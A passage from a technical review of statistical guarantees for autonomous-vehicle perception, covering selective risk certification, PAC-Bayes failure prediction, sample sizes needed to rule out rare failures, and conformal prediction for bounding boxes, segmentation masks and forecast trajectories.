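Fixed-sequence testing is a less conservative correction that uses the fact that strict thresholds are usually safer than loose ones. The developer tests each threshold at the full 5% level, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Because the 5% isn't divided among the thresholds, the example passes as long as every stricter threshold has passed too.

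The table shows the lowest target that 30 errors in 6,000 accepted scenes can support at 95% confidence.

| How the developer chose the threshold | Failure chance allowed per test | Lowest target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before seeing the data | 5% | 0.68% |
| Selection with Guaranteed Risk, 14 steps | 0.36% | 0.80% |
| Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | 0.25% | 0.81% |
| Bonferroni, 1,001 thresholds | 0.005% | 0.96% |
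| Fixed sequence, all stricter thresholds passed | 5% | 0.68% |

A fixed sequence can stop too early because it starts with the strictest thresholds, which may accept too few cases to certify the target risk even if none is an error. Certifying a risk below 0.75% takes about 400 accepted cases without an error, so a sequence that begins with a threshold accepting 200 stops immediately. A single error among the most confident cases can also stop it. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points and divide the budget among them.

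One test of selective classification on ImageNet used 5,000 calibration images and a grid of 1,001 thresholds, leaving out any threshold that accepted fewer than 25 images. The target was an error rate of 15% with 90% confidence. The test shows that the method works at scale, but that target is far too loose for a pedestrian detector.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) keeps the naive rule, which takes the smallest threshold that meets the target on the calibration data. It bounds how far the error can exceed the target by analysing the rule's stability, which is roughly how much its result can change when the data change slightly. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a developer with one unlucky set could still exceed the target.

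A system can meet a bound on risk by accepting almost no cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore gives an upper bound on the risk and a lower bound on the acceptance rate that hold simultaneously, even when the developer chooses the thresholds from a grid after seeing the results. The procedure uses one part of the data to train the model and its score, a second to fix the grid and the targets, and a third, only once, for certification. If no threshold meets both targets, it reports that the task is infeasible.

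On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, Yu and Liu's method certified an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality did. On ADE20K, another collection of labelled scenes, the Hoeffding-based method did better. Yu and Liu assume independent data from one distribution and claim no robustness to distribution shift.

### Certifying whole runs instead of images

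All these methods count errors on single cases, but for a vehicle the outcome of the entire manoeuvre matters. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) certifies a warning system for entire runs. A robot follows a fixed control policy, and a separate network, the failure predictor, processes the camera images and issues a warning if it predicts that the robot will fail. A missed failure is a run in which the robot fails without a prior warning, and a false alarm is a warning in a run that would have succeeded.

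Images within a run depend heavily on one another, so Farid and colleagues count each run as one case. They assume that the environments, such as the arrangements of obstacles, are independent draws from one distribution and that future environments come from the same distribution.

Their bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Instead of one predictor, the method learns a probability distribution over predictors. It starts from a distribution $P$, fixed before it sees the certification data, and uses those data to move to a better distribution $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $N$ environments,

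$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{error on the } N \text{ environments} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. The bound holds for every $Q$ at once, so the same environments can be used both to train the predictor and to certify it. The more training changes the predictor, the wider the margin becomes.

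Farid and colleagues tested a drone that flies between obstacles and a robot arm that picks up mugs. For the drone, they used 10,000 simulated environments to train $P$ and another 10,000 to train and certify $Q$. For the arm, they used 5,000 for each purpose. The "error" in the table is the share of all runs that were missed failures or false alarms, measured in new simulations and on real hardware.

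| Task | Robot fails (simulated) | Certified error | Simulated error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 13.3% |

The certified errors are only about three percentage points above the simulated ones, which is close for a bound of this type. The hardware results are weaker evidence because they come from 15 runs per drone setting and 30 per arm setting, and the bound strictly covers only new simulated environments. The arm's middle policy exceeded its bound with four errors in 30 runs, but three errors would have put it well below.

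The drone's two predictors caught every failure in the hardware tests, but there were only 11. By the exact binomial bound, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, even if the two are treated as a single predictor.

A low total error can also hide missed failures. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which one run in eight fails and the observations are noisy. The predictor with the lowest total error then never warns, so it is wrong in only 12.5% of runs but misses every failure. They therefore derive another bound that weights missed failures and false alarms separately, so that the developer can limit each. The precision of this bound depends on the number of examples of the rarer outcome in the data, which for a good driving system is failure.

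That dependence becomes a serious obstacle as robots improve. The policies in these experiments succeeded in at most about 88% of runs, and Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate may require very many samples. Under the formula above, 10,000 environments give a margin of about two percentage points at 95% confidence, even if training leaves $P$ unchanged and the predictor makes no errors. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take nearly six million environments.

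### What the certified number is a rate of

Suppose a developer has certified a frame error rate of 0.1% for a camera that takes ten frames a second. If the system accepts all 36,000 frames in an hour, the certificate permits 36 wrong frames an hour. Most of these errors do not cause a crash, because they involve objects far from the vehicle's path or last for one frame, after which the detector finds the object again.

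How the errors are spread over time matters more than their number. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a vehicle approaching a stopped car. A tracker keeps objects from earlier frames and drops the stopped car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash, so in this scenario it takes 14 misses in a row to cause one.

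Misses in consecutive frames are not independent, because whatever causes a miss in one frame, such as glare or a car's unusual shape, is normally still there a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, each with a probability of 0.1%, 14 in a row would have a probability of $10^{-42}$. But if each miss is followed by another with a probability of 90%, the 36 wrong frames an hour arrive in about 3.6 runs averaging ten frames, and a quarter of these runs last 14 frames or more. That is almost one run of that length an hour at the same frame error rate. Such a run causes a crash only if it coincides with a stopped car in the vehicle's path.

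A frame error rate does not measure how failures cluster, so it cannot distinguish a harmless detector from a dangerous one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this clustering with a separate parameter, the probability that a program's next run fails when the last one did.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car with imperfect perception following another vehicle. The car avoided more collisions as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, with no further improvement above that. The length of the gaps without a detection had a much larger effect. With short gaps, the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the other vehicle fairly rarely.

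### From frame errors to crashes

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that safety arguments often omit this step. It quotes two sample claims from an earlier template for such arguments: that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detector's figure affects the crash rate.

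Their own approach starts from the crashes. For each hazardous scenario, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic, engineers work out which sequences of perception errors would make the vehicle act dangerously. The rate of crashes caused by perception is then roughly

$$\sum_{\text{scenarios}} (\text{rate of scenario}) \times P(\text{error sequence} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{both}).$$

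Tests of the detector provide evidence for the middle factor, which Salay and colleagues break down further by conditions that affect perception. The other factors depend on traffic and on how the vehicle and other road users react. The argument also requires that engineers have found all the dangerous error sequences and every other component works as designed.

For a selective-risk bound, a developer could therefore define a case as one approach to a stopped car, and an error as a gap in detection long enough to cause a crash. The binomial bound still applies, but each case now requires data from a whole encounter instead of one image. The three factors also need their own bounds. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the product of the three bounds is guaranteed to hold with only 85% confidence.

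### How many cases a rare failure needs

The binomial bound takes a simple form when the model makes no errors at all. The probability of $n$ correct cases in a row is $(1-p)^n$ if the true failure rate is $p$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) derives the same requirement for fatal accidents per kilometre. This requirement assumes that no failures occur, and a single failure raises the number to about $4.7/p$.

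| Failure rate to rule out | Independent cases without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Only accepted cases count, so a model that accepts 60% of its inputs needs about 5,000 labelled cases to reach the 2,995 accepted cases in the second row. The cases must be independent, so a drive with thousands of frames may count as only a few cases. This is why Patel and Jung could not certify any limit when they counted recordings. A developer who wants separate bounds for rain, night and other regions needs this much data in each region, and somewhat more for all the bounds to hold at once.

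A well-planned test programme can therefore verify an error rate of 1% or 0.1% per encounter. A company with a large fleet can verify a rate of 0.01%, although at that level mistakes in the human labels could outnumber the model's.

For death rates, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatality. By the $3/p$ rule, this corresponds to a limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives 844 million miles, because it sets a stricter limit of 0.71 per 100 million and doubles the result as a safety factor. Strictly, the count of miles restarts whenever the company changes the software in a way that could affect safety.

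Evidence from outside the test drives can reduce the required mileage. The 2019 paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with a limited amount of prior confidence in the vehicle and assumes the worst about everything else. In one example, this lowers the requirement from 275 million to 69 million miles, but the developer then has to justify the prior confidence. The advantage also depends on a test record with no deaths. A later version of the study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), finds that in a case with 43 deaths, the necessary mileage is "prohibitively high" with every method it compares.

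Splitting the crash rate into factors is more promising, because a developer can test a rare scenario far more often than it occurs on the road. Suppose a vehicle comes up behind a stopped car once an hour, and the developer wants to show that a dangerous gap in detection happens in fewer than one in 100,000 of these encounters. That takes about 300,000 encounters without such a gap, or 300,000 hours of driving on the road. Staging the encounters on a test track or in simulation would take much less time, but the bound would then apply to real traffic only if they were as difficult for the detector as the real ones.

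## What does conformal prediction guarantee about detected objects?

With conformal prediction, the developer sets a tolerated error rate and then enlarges every prediction, for example by adding a margin around each box, until the predictions meet that rate. The basic guarantee covers only the boxes the detector draws, and extending it to pedestrians the detector misses takes further work.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

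The usual version is called split conformal prediction. Take a single coordinate, the position of the right-hand edge of a pedestrian's box. The developer then

1. chooses a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ and a nonconformity score, here the distance in pixels between the predicted edge and the true one;
2. computes this score for each of the $n$ calibration cases;
3. takes the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$;
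4. returns, for each new case, every position whose score is at most $q$.

With 19 calibration pedestrians and a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 pixels and the detector puts a new pedestrian's edge at pixel 640, the prediction set runs from 628 to 652.

The proof that this set has 90% coverage uses only the ranks of the scores. Add the new pedestrian's score, which nobody knows yet, to the 19 calibration scores. If the 20 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. It is at most $q$ exactly when it is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20. In general,

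$$P(\text{the set contains the truth}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Equal scores can only raise this probability, and rounding $k$ up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to it. The argument does not depend on the detector's accuracy, which affects only the width of the sets. But the developer must fix the network and the score before looking at the calibration set.

The procedure also needs enough cases. A $k$-th smallest score exists only if $k \le n$, which means

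$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A miss rate of 10% therefore requires at least 9 calibration cases, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the developer must set $q$ to infinity and return every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. With exactly the minimum, $q$ is the largest error in the calibration set, so one badly labelled pedestrian can determine the margin for every detected pedestrian.

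### Coverage for one particular calibration set

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over new cases and possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one calibration set.

If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the distribution of coverage is known exactly. For a fixed threshold $q$, coverage is $F(q)$, the share of all future scores that are at most $q$. Applying $F$ to the $n$ calibration scores gives $n$ independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. Coverage is the $k$-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. The table shows the consequences for a miss rate of 10%.

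| Calibration cases | Rank $k$ of the threshold | Coverage for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 89.5% to 90.5% |

The average is 90% in every row, but nearly half of all calibration sets give less than that.

A two-level guarantee removes this dependence on luck, up to a stated confidence, by using a higher rank. The tail of this Beta distribution equals a binomial tail, so the calculation is the same as for a certified error rate. The developer picks the smallest $k$ for which

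$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k) \le \delta.$$

With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 916th. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses a two-level guarantee because the cruise control keeps the same calibration set throughout its operation. The paper applies Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the quantile level by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ and would require about the 939th smallest score in this example.

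The minimum number of cases rises too. For a miss rate of 0.1%, it goes from 999 to 2,995, which is also the number of failure-free cases needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction counts each case as either covered or missed, but many perception errors come in degrees. A detector that finds nine of ten pedestrians in an image has done better than one that finds none. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) extends the method to losses that reflect this difference.

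Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, set it out as follows. A setting $\lambda$ controls how generous the prediction sets are. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ on case $i$ lies between 0 and $B$, never increases as $\lambda$ grows, and reaches zero at the largest $\lambda$. Write $\bar L(\lambda)$ for the average loss on the $n$ calibration cases. The developer picks the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

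$$\frac{n\,\bar L(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$. For example, with 999 calibration images, a loss between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 5\%$, the average calibration loss must be at most 4.9%.

The extra $B$ stands in for the unknown loss on the new case. Someone who knew that loss could pick the smallest $\lambda$ at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. Since the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected loss at that setting would also be at most $\alpha$. The developer doesn't know the loss and assumes its worst value, $B$, which never lowers $\lambda$ and so never raises the loss.

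If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) notes that the minimum number of cases also has the same form, $n \ge B/\alpha - 1$.

The result is an average over images, so a 5% limit on the share of missed pedestrians would allow a detector to miss everyone in one image out of twenty. It is also an average over calibration sets, so a developer who wants a two-level guarantee for such a loss can use Learn then Test, which certifies thresholds by hypothesis testing.

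### From one edge to a whole box

A box has four coordinates, and a margin that covers each of them 90% of the time may cover all four less often. The Bonferroni correction bounds the miss rate for the whole box by adding up the four coordinates' miss rates. A miss rate of 10% per coordinate guarantees only 60% coverage for the box, and guaranteeing 90% requires a miss rate of 2.5% per coordinate. The correction holds however the four errors are related, but it makes the margins wider than necessary when the errors tend to occur together.

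De Grancey and colleagues applied this method to pedestrians in 2022, using a margin of fixed width. They compared margins calibrated per coordinate, per box and per image, and found the first two better suited to locating pedestrians, according to *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026).

A fixed margin suits few objects well. Twenty pixels may be more than the width of a distant pedestrian and almost nothing beside a nearby lorry. The remedy is to divide each error by an uncertainty estimate $\hat\sigma(x)$ that the detector supplies for that box:

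$$s = \frac{|\hat y - y|}{\hat\sigma(x)}, \qquad \text{set} = [\,\hat y - q\hat\sigma(x),\; \hat y + q\hat\sigma(x)\,].$$

If $q$ is 3, an edge with an estimated uncertainty of 2 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and one with an estimated uncertainty of 15 pixels gets a margin of 45. Coverage holds even if the estimates are poor, but the large margins are then on the wrong edges.

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, take the estimate from the disagreement among several detectors. They also try a detector that predicts a lower and an upper limit for each edge, and the conformal step then moves these limits outwards or inwards. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites their result on the COCO photograph collection, where the conformal boxes reached 88% coverage against a target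 of 90%, while an ensemble of detectors without conformal calibration reached 21%.

Timans and colleagues also account for misclassified objects. They calibrate margins separately for each class, so a cyclist whom the detector takes for a pedestrian could get the wrong margin. Their method therefore builds a set of classes that contains the true one 99% of the time, and uses the widest margin of any class in that set.

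They multiply the two coverage rates, treating the two steps as independent. Ries and colleagues doubt this, because occlusion and distance make an object harder both to classify and to locate, so they assume only that the two kinds of error are not negatively related. The product is then still a valid lower bound. The choice of assumption hardly affects the bound. With miss rates of 1% for the class and 40% for the box, the product is 59.4%, while subtracting both miss rates from 100% gives 59% and needs neither assumption.

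### Results on three driving datasets

Ries and colleagues tested fixed and scaled margins on three sets of road images: KITTI, BDD and CODA. CODA is a collection of unusual objects and situations. They trained one detector on KITTI and another on BDD, and also used the BDD detector for CODA. In each of 100 runs, they randomly chose 80% of a dataset's detections for calibration and tested on the rest.

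The table gives results for a miss rate of 10% per coordinate. Overlap is the area the true box and the enlarged box share, divided by the area they cover together.

| | KITTI | BDD | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed box coverage | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Observed, fixed margin | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Observed, scaled margin | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Overlap, fixed margin | 75.0% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Overlap, scaled margin | 80.4% | 46.2% | 50.6% |

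Further adjustments to the uncertainty estimates lowered coverage slightly, to 69% on CODA. Every result is still well above the guaranteed 60%. If errors in the four coordinates were independent, coverage would be $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so the errors do tend to occur together. Timans and colleagues use a different correction that takes advantage of this dependence to produce tighter boxes.

However, a box that misses its object a quarter of the time is little use to a planner. A 99% guarantee for the box would require a miss rate of 0.25% per coordinate, which means wider margins. The margins are already substantial on BDD and CODA, where the overlap is 45%, so an enlarged box that contains its object has more than twice the object's area.

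Ries and colleagues also ran the two-step method on KITTI at 5% per coordinate. Coverage rose from 76% to 88% with scaled margins, and overlap fell from 77% to 70%. They did not run it on BDD or CODA because the detector's class predictions were less certain there, which would have produced larger class sets and overly wide boxes.

Ries and colleagues call their CODA experiment an evaluation under distribution shift, but the shift applies only to the detector, which was trained on BDD. They calibrated the margins on CODA. The calibration and test detections were drawn at random from the same collection, so coverage had to hold however poorly the detector performed on unfamiliar scenes. The experiment shows that a developer can recalibrate an old detector for new conditions, given labelled data from them. Testing whether a calibration carries over to new conditions would have required applying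 the BDD margins to CODA unchanged.

The results also leave out every object that the detector failed to find, and a detector may well miss more objects in unfamiliar scenes.

### Objects the detector never finds

A conformal margin can only be added to a box that the detector has already produced. Timans and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only for objects that the detector finds. Suppose the detector finds 850 of 1,000 pedestrians. If 90% of those 850 fall inside their enlarged boxes, the guarantee holds as stated, but only 765 of the 1,000 pedestrians are inside a box meant for them.

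Discarding doubtful detections can make the conformal result look better even though the system misses more pedestrians. The remaining pedestrians are probably easier to locate, so the margins shrink.

One remedy is to give a missing prediction an infinite nonconformity score, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) does for the positions of objects around a robot. If the detector misses 15% of calibration pedestrians and the tolerated miss rate is 10%, the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set is the whole plane, because no finite margin can make up for that many misses. If the detector misses few enough, the threshold stays finite, but the system can return the whole plane for a missing prediction only if it has some other indication that an object is there.

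Andéol and colleagues instead calibrate the confidence threshold that decides which boxes to keep. Their method, Sequential Conformal Risk Control, works in two steps:

1. It lowers the confidence threshold until the detector keeps enough boxes. One version of the loss is 1 whenever an image has fewer boxes than objects. A milder version is the shortfall as a share of the objects.
2. It pairs each true object with the nearest remaining box, then calibrates the margins and class sets so that the losses on location and class stay below their own limits.

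The first step only counts boxes, so three boxes around lamp posts would satisfy it in an image with three pedestrians. The second step accounts for missed pedestrians by pairing each one with some box, perhaps a distant one, and increasing the margin until the box covers enough of the pedestrian. The margin becomes large when the detector misses many objects, and the method fails when an image has no boxes. Taylor and colleagues report that in earlier work on railway signals by Andéol and colleagues, which kept the confidence threshold fixed, two of three detectors could not meet the target.

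Choosing both thresholds on the same calibration set would normally break the guarantee, so the method calibrates the margins with a slightly stricter confidence threshold than the one it applies to new images. Lowering the confidence threshold can also change the pairing and increase the loss. Conformal risk control requires a loss that does not increase as the threshold is lowered, so Andéol and colleagues replace the loss with an upper bound that meets this requirement.

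They tested the method on COCO with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The loss limits were 2% for the box count and 5% each for location and class. With the DETR detector, the measured losses stayed at or very close to these limits, but the usefulness of the sets depended heavily on how the method defined the "nearest" box. The table shows the best result for each definition, where enlargement is the square root of the increase in area.

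| Pairing of objects and boxes | Enlargement of the box | Classes in the set |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| By class | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

Pairing by position gives tight boxes, but the nearest box may belong to a different kind of object, so the class set has to be very large. Pairing by class keeps the class set smaller, but the boxes have to be very large because the matched box may be far from the object. Mixing the two still leaves almost nine classes per object, which is too vague for many driving decisions. DETR kept 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss for the box count, and the guarantee does not limit how many of them are false alarms.

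Predicted boxes can meet their coverage target despite a software error, and the published experiments probably contain one. When Taylor and colleagues reran the official code with a different detector, YOLOv8x, the boxes in one configuration had to be enlarged by a factor of only 1.24, compared with the published 4.54. They traced the difference to the code rescaling boxes incorrectly when it processes several images together. With eight images at a time, the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 45.1 to 10.7, and the enlargement factor on a small subset rose to 4.70.

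The published location loss was still 4.9%, within the 5% limit. Calibration had compensated for the misplaced boxes by making them huge, so the error was visible only in their size. Taylor and colleagues call this cause only likely because they confirmed it for one configuration, with 300 calibration images.

### The price of finding more objects

Taylor and colleagues apply conformal risk control directly to missed road users. Their loss is the share of true objects in an image that have no matching box above the confidence threshold, where a match requires an overlap of at least 50%. Unlike a box count, this loss takes location into account. They set a separate threshold for each weather or lighting condition and allow an average loss of 20%.

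On DAWN, a set of road images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in the test images, so the guarantee held. It also produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD's night-time images, meeting the same limit on missed objects led to 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a car could not drive if it braked for all of them.

The detector also missed 11% to 18% of objects even with the threshold set almost to zero. No threshold can certify a limit below that rate, so achieving a lower limit requires a better detector or another sensor. Even a lower limit could mislead, because the loss is averaged over all images, and Andéol and colleagues assign a loss of zero to images without objects. If half the images show an empty road, a limit of 20% allows an average loss of 40% in the other half.

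The conformal threshold fixes the misses and leaves the number of false alarms to chance. Taylor and colleagues propose letting the developer choose the exchange rate between the two instead. Suppose that avoiding one miss is worth $\lambda$ false alarms, and that a box is real with probability $p$. Keeping the box costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$, so the system should keep it when

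$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 99$, it keeps every box that has at least a 1% chance of being real. Like Chow's rule, it minimises the expected cost only if the probabilities are accurate. It has no guarantee on misses yet. Taylor and colleagues, whose paper is work in progress, plan to add one by applying conformal risk control to $\lambda$.

A guarantee on false alarms, such as the limit that Patel and Jung apply to laser-scan detections, has the opposite weakness. A frame with no accepted boxes counts as having no wrong boxes, so a threshold that rejects almost everything meets any limit. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct boxes that each threshold accepts, because rejecting a correct box withholds a detected car from the planner.

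### Marking pixels instead of drawing boxes

Segmentation labels every pixel, so the prediction set can be a region of the image. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the standard use of conformal risk control here. The system marks every pixel whose estimated probability of belonging to the object is at least $\tau$, and the loss is the share of the object's pixels that it leaves out:

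$$L(\tau) = 1 - \frac{|\text{marked pixels} \cap \text{true pixels}|}{|\text{true pixels}|}.$$

The developer lowers $\tau$ until the average calibration loss, with the usual correction, meets the limit. The loss includes missed objects because no object has to be found first. But a small missed object adds little to it. If a distant pedestrian covers 200 of the 20,000 pixels that belong to people in an image, missing that person completely adds only 1% to the loss.

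Meeting the guarantee again produces false alarms. Taylor and colleagues cite a test by Blot and colleagues on medical images, where the target was to find 90% of polyp pixels. With ordinary conformal risk control, only 39.5% of the marked pixels belonged to a polyp. Adapting the threshold to each image raised this to 45.7%.

A mask of possible obstacles should err on the large side, but a mask of drivable road should err on the small side, because one that is too large may include a kerb or a ditch. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) shrink a predicted mask, either by raising the probability threshold or by trimming its edge. They calibrate the amount of shrinking so that the share of wrong pixels stays below a tolerance with high probability. They too tested their method on polyps, where it met its target. Applying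 it to a drivable-road mask would protect against driving off the road, but it could also remove so much of the mask that the car has no marked road left to drive on.

### Using the size of a set to abstain

A developer can make the vehicle use its fallback when a prediction set is too large to act on. For boxes, this works only if the margins vary. A fixed margin is the same for a clear view of a pedestrian and a blurred one, so it can't be used to tell them apart. With scaled margins, the developer could set a limit of 30 pixels. An edge with a margin of 6 pixels would pass, and one with a margin of 45 would make the car slow down.

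A better limit depends on what the planner would do. A wide margin around a pedestrian far from the road may not affect any decision, while a narrower one that reaches into the car's lane does. The same applies to classes. Andéol and colleagues note that a set containing "pedestrian", "animal" and "cyclist" can still be informative, because all three may call for a similar response. A set containing "pedestrian" and "traffic sign" leaves unclear whether the object could move, so the planner either assumes a pedestrian or abstains.

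An empty class set also needs a rule. In one of the looser settings that Andéol and colleagues tested, DETR's class sets contained 0.67 classes on average, so at least a third of them must have been empty. An empty set means no class had a high enough probability, but the box may still contain an object. In the two-step method, an empty set would also leave the box without a margin, so Ries and colleagues always include the most probable class.

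Once the system abstains on large prediction sets, the original coverage guarantee no longer applies to the remaining cases. If 10% of all sets miss the truth and the system abstains on 20% of all sets, the misses could all be among the remaining 80%, giving a miss rate of 12.5%. The developer would have to recalibrate for the accepted cases.

Set size also doesn't help when the detector draws no box for a pedestrian. A mask of possible obstacles can help, because it may spread across the lane even when no box passes the threshold, and the car can then slow down. The mask still depends on the network giving the pedestrian's pixels some probability of being an obstacle.

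## What does conformal prediction guarantee about forecasts and the plans built on them?

A margin around a pedestrian's box shows where the pedestrian may be now. A planner also needs a prediction set for the pedestrian's whole path over the next few seconds. This set is usually a tube made of a circle around each predicted position, with wider circles further into the future. If the pedestrian stays inside the tube and the vehicle stays outside it, they don't collide.

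### One score for a whole path

The positions along a path are closely related, so a pedestrian who is ahead of the forecast after one second is usually still ahead after two. Single time steps are therefore not exchangeable, but whole paths can be, so each recorded path counts as one calibration case, however many positions it contains.

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the true position at time step $t$. The simplest method computes a separate conformal threshold for $e_t$ at each step, as *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does. Each threshold is the radius of a circle around the predicted position, and each circle contains the true position with a set probability, say 95%. But the chance that at least one circle misses can be as high as the sum of the individual miss rates, as with the four coordinates of a box. With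 30 steps, that sum is 150%, so the method gives no useful guarantee that the whole path stays inside the circles.

One remedy is to divide the allowed probability $\delta$ that the path leaves the tube equally among the $T$ steps, giving each a miss rate of $\delta/T$. Stankeviciute and colleagues used this method for forecasting in 2021, and *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) brought it into motion planning. The method needs a lot of data. With 30 steps and a $\delta$ of 5%, each step may miss one path in 600, so a finite threshold requires at least 599 calibration paths.

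The alternative is to give the whole path one score, the largest normalised error:

$$s = \max_{t} \frac{e_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is a typical error at step $t$, fixed before calibration. Ordinary split conformal prediction turns the scores of the calibration paths into a threshold $q$, and the circle at step $t$ gets the radius $q\sigma_t$. A path stays in the tube exactly when its score is at most $q$, so there is only one event to cover and no budget to divide. For a 5% miss rate, 19 calibration paths are enough for a finite threshold.

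The table shows the calculation for one path, with a threshold of 2.

| Seconds ahead | Typical error | Error on this path | Ratio | Tube radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m | 0.36 m | 1.2 | 0.6 m |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 0.72 m | 0.9 | 1.6 m |
| 3 | 1.5 m | 2.40 m | 1.6 | 3.0 m |

The path's score is 1.6, so the path stays inside the tube. If the score didn't use the typical errors, the last step would nearly always determine it, and the tube would be as wide after one second as after three.

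In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) use some of the calibration paths to choose a weight for each time step. They pick the weights that give the smallest threshold on those paths. The weights must add up to one so that they can't all shrink to zero. They then calculate the actual threshold from the remaining paths.

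Both methods were tested on simulated pedestrians, with 20 steps over 2.5 seconds and a target of 95%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the tubes with a divided budget contained 99.5% of the test paths, while those with a single score contained 95.6% and were much smaller. Dividing the budget allowed a miss rate of only 0.25% per step, so with 646 calibration paths, each radius had to equal the largest calibration error at that step.

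The difference is larger with several road users. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) divides the budget among road users as well as steps. With ten road users and 30 steps, a 5% budget would need at least 5,999 calibration paths. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead takes the largest error over all steps and road users. That brings the minimum back to 19, but each calibration case is now a whole scene, and the least predictable road user in it determines the score.

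### Forecasts with several possible futures

A car approaching a T-junction may turn left or right, and a good forecaster outputs both paths. Suppose the developer scores only the most probable path, which takes the wrong turn 20% of the time. If the tolerated miss rate is 10%, the threshold must be large enough to include many of those wrong turns. The single tube around the predicted path then stretches from one arm of the junction to the other, including the space between them where no car will go.

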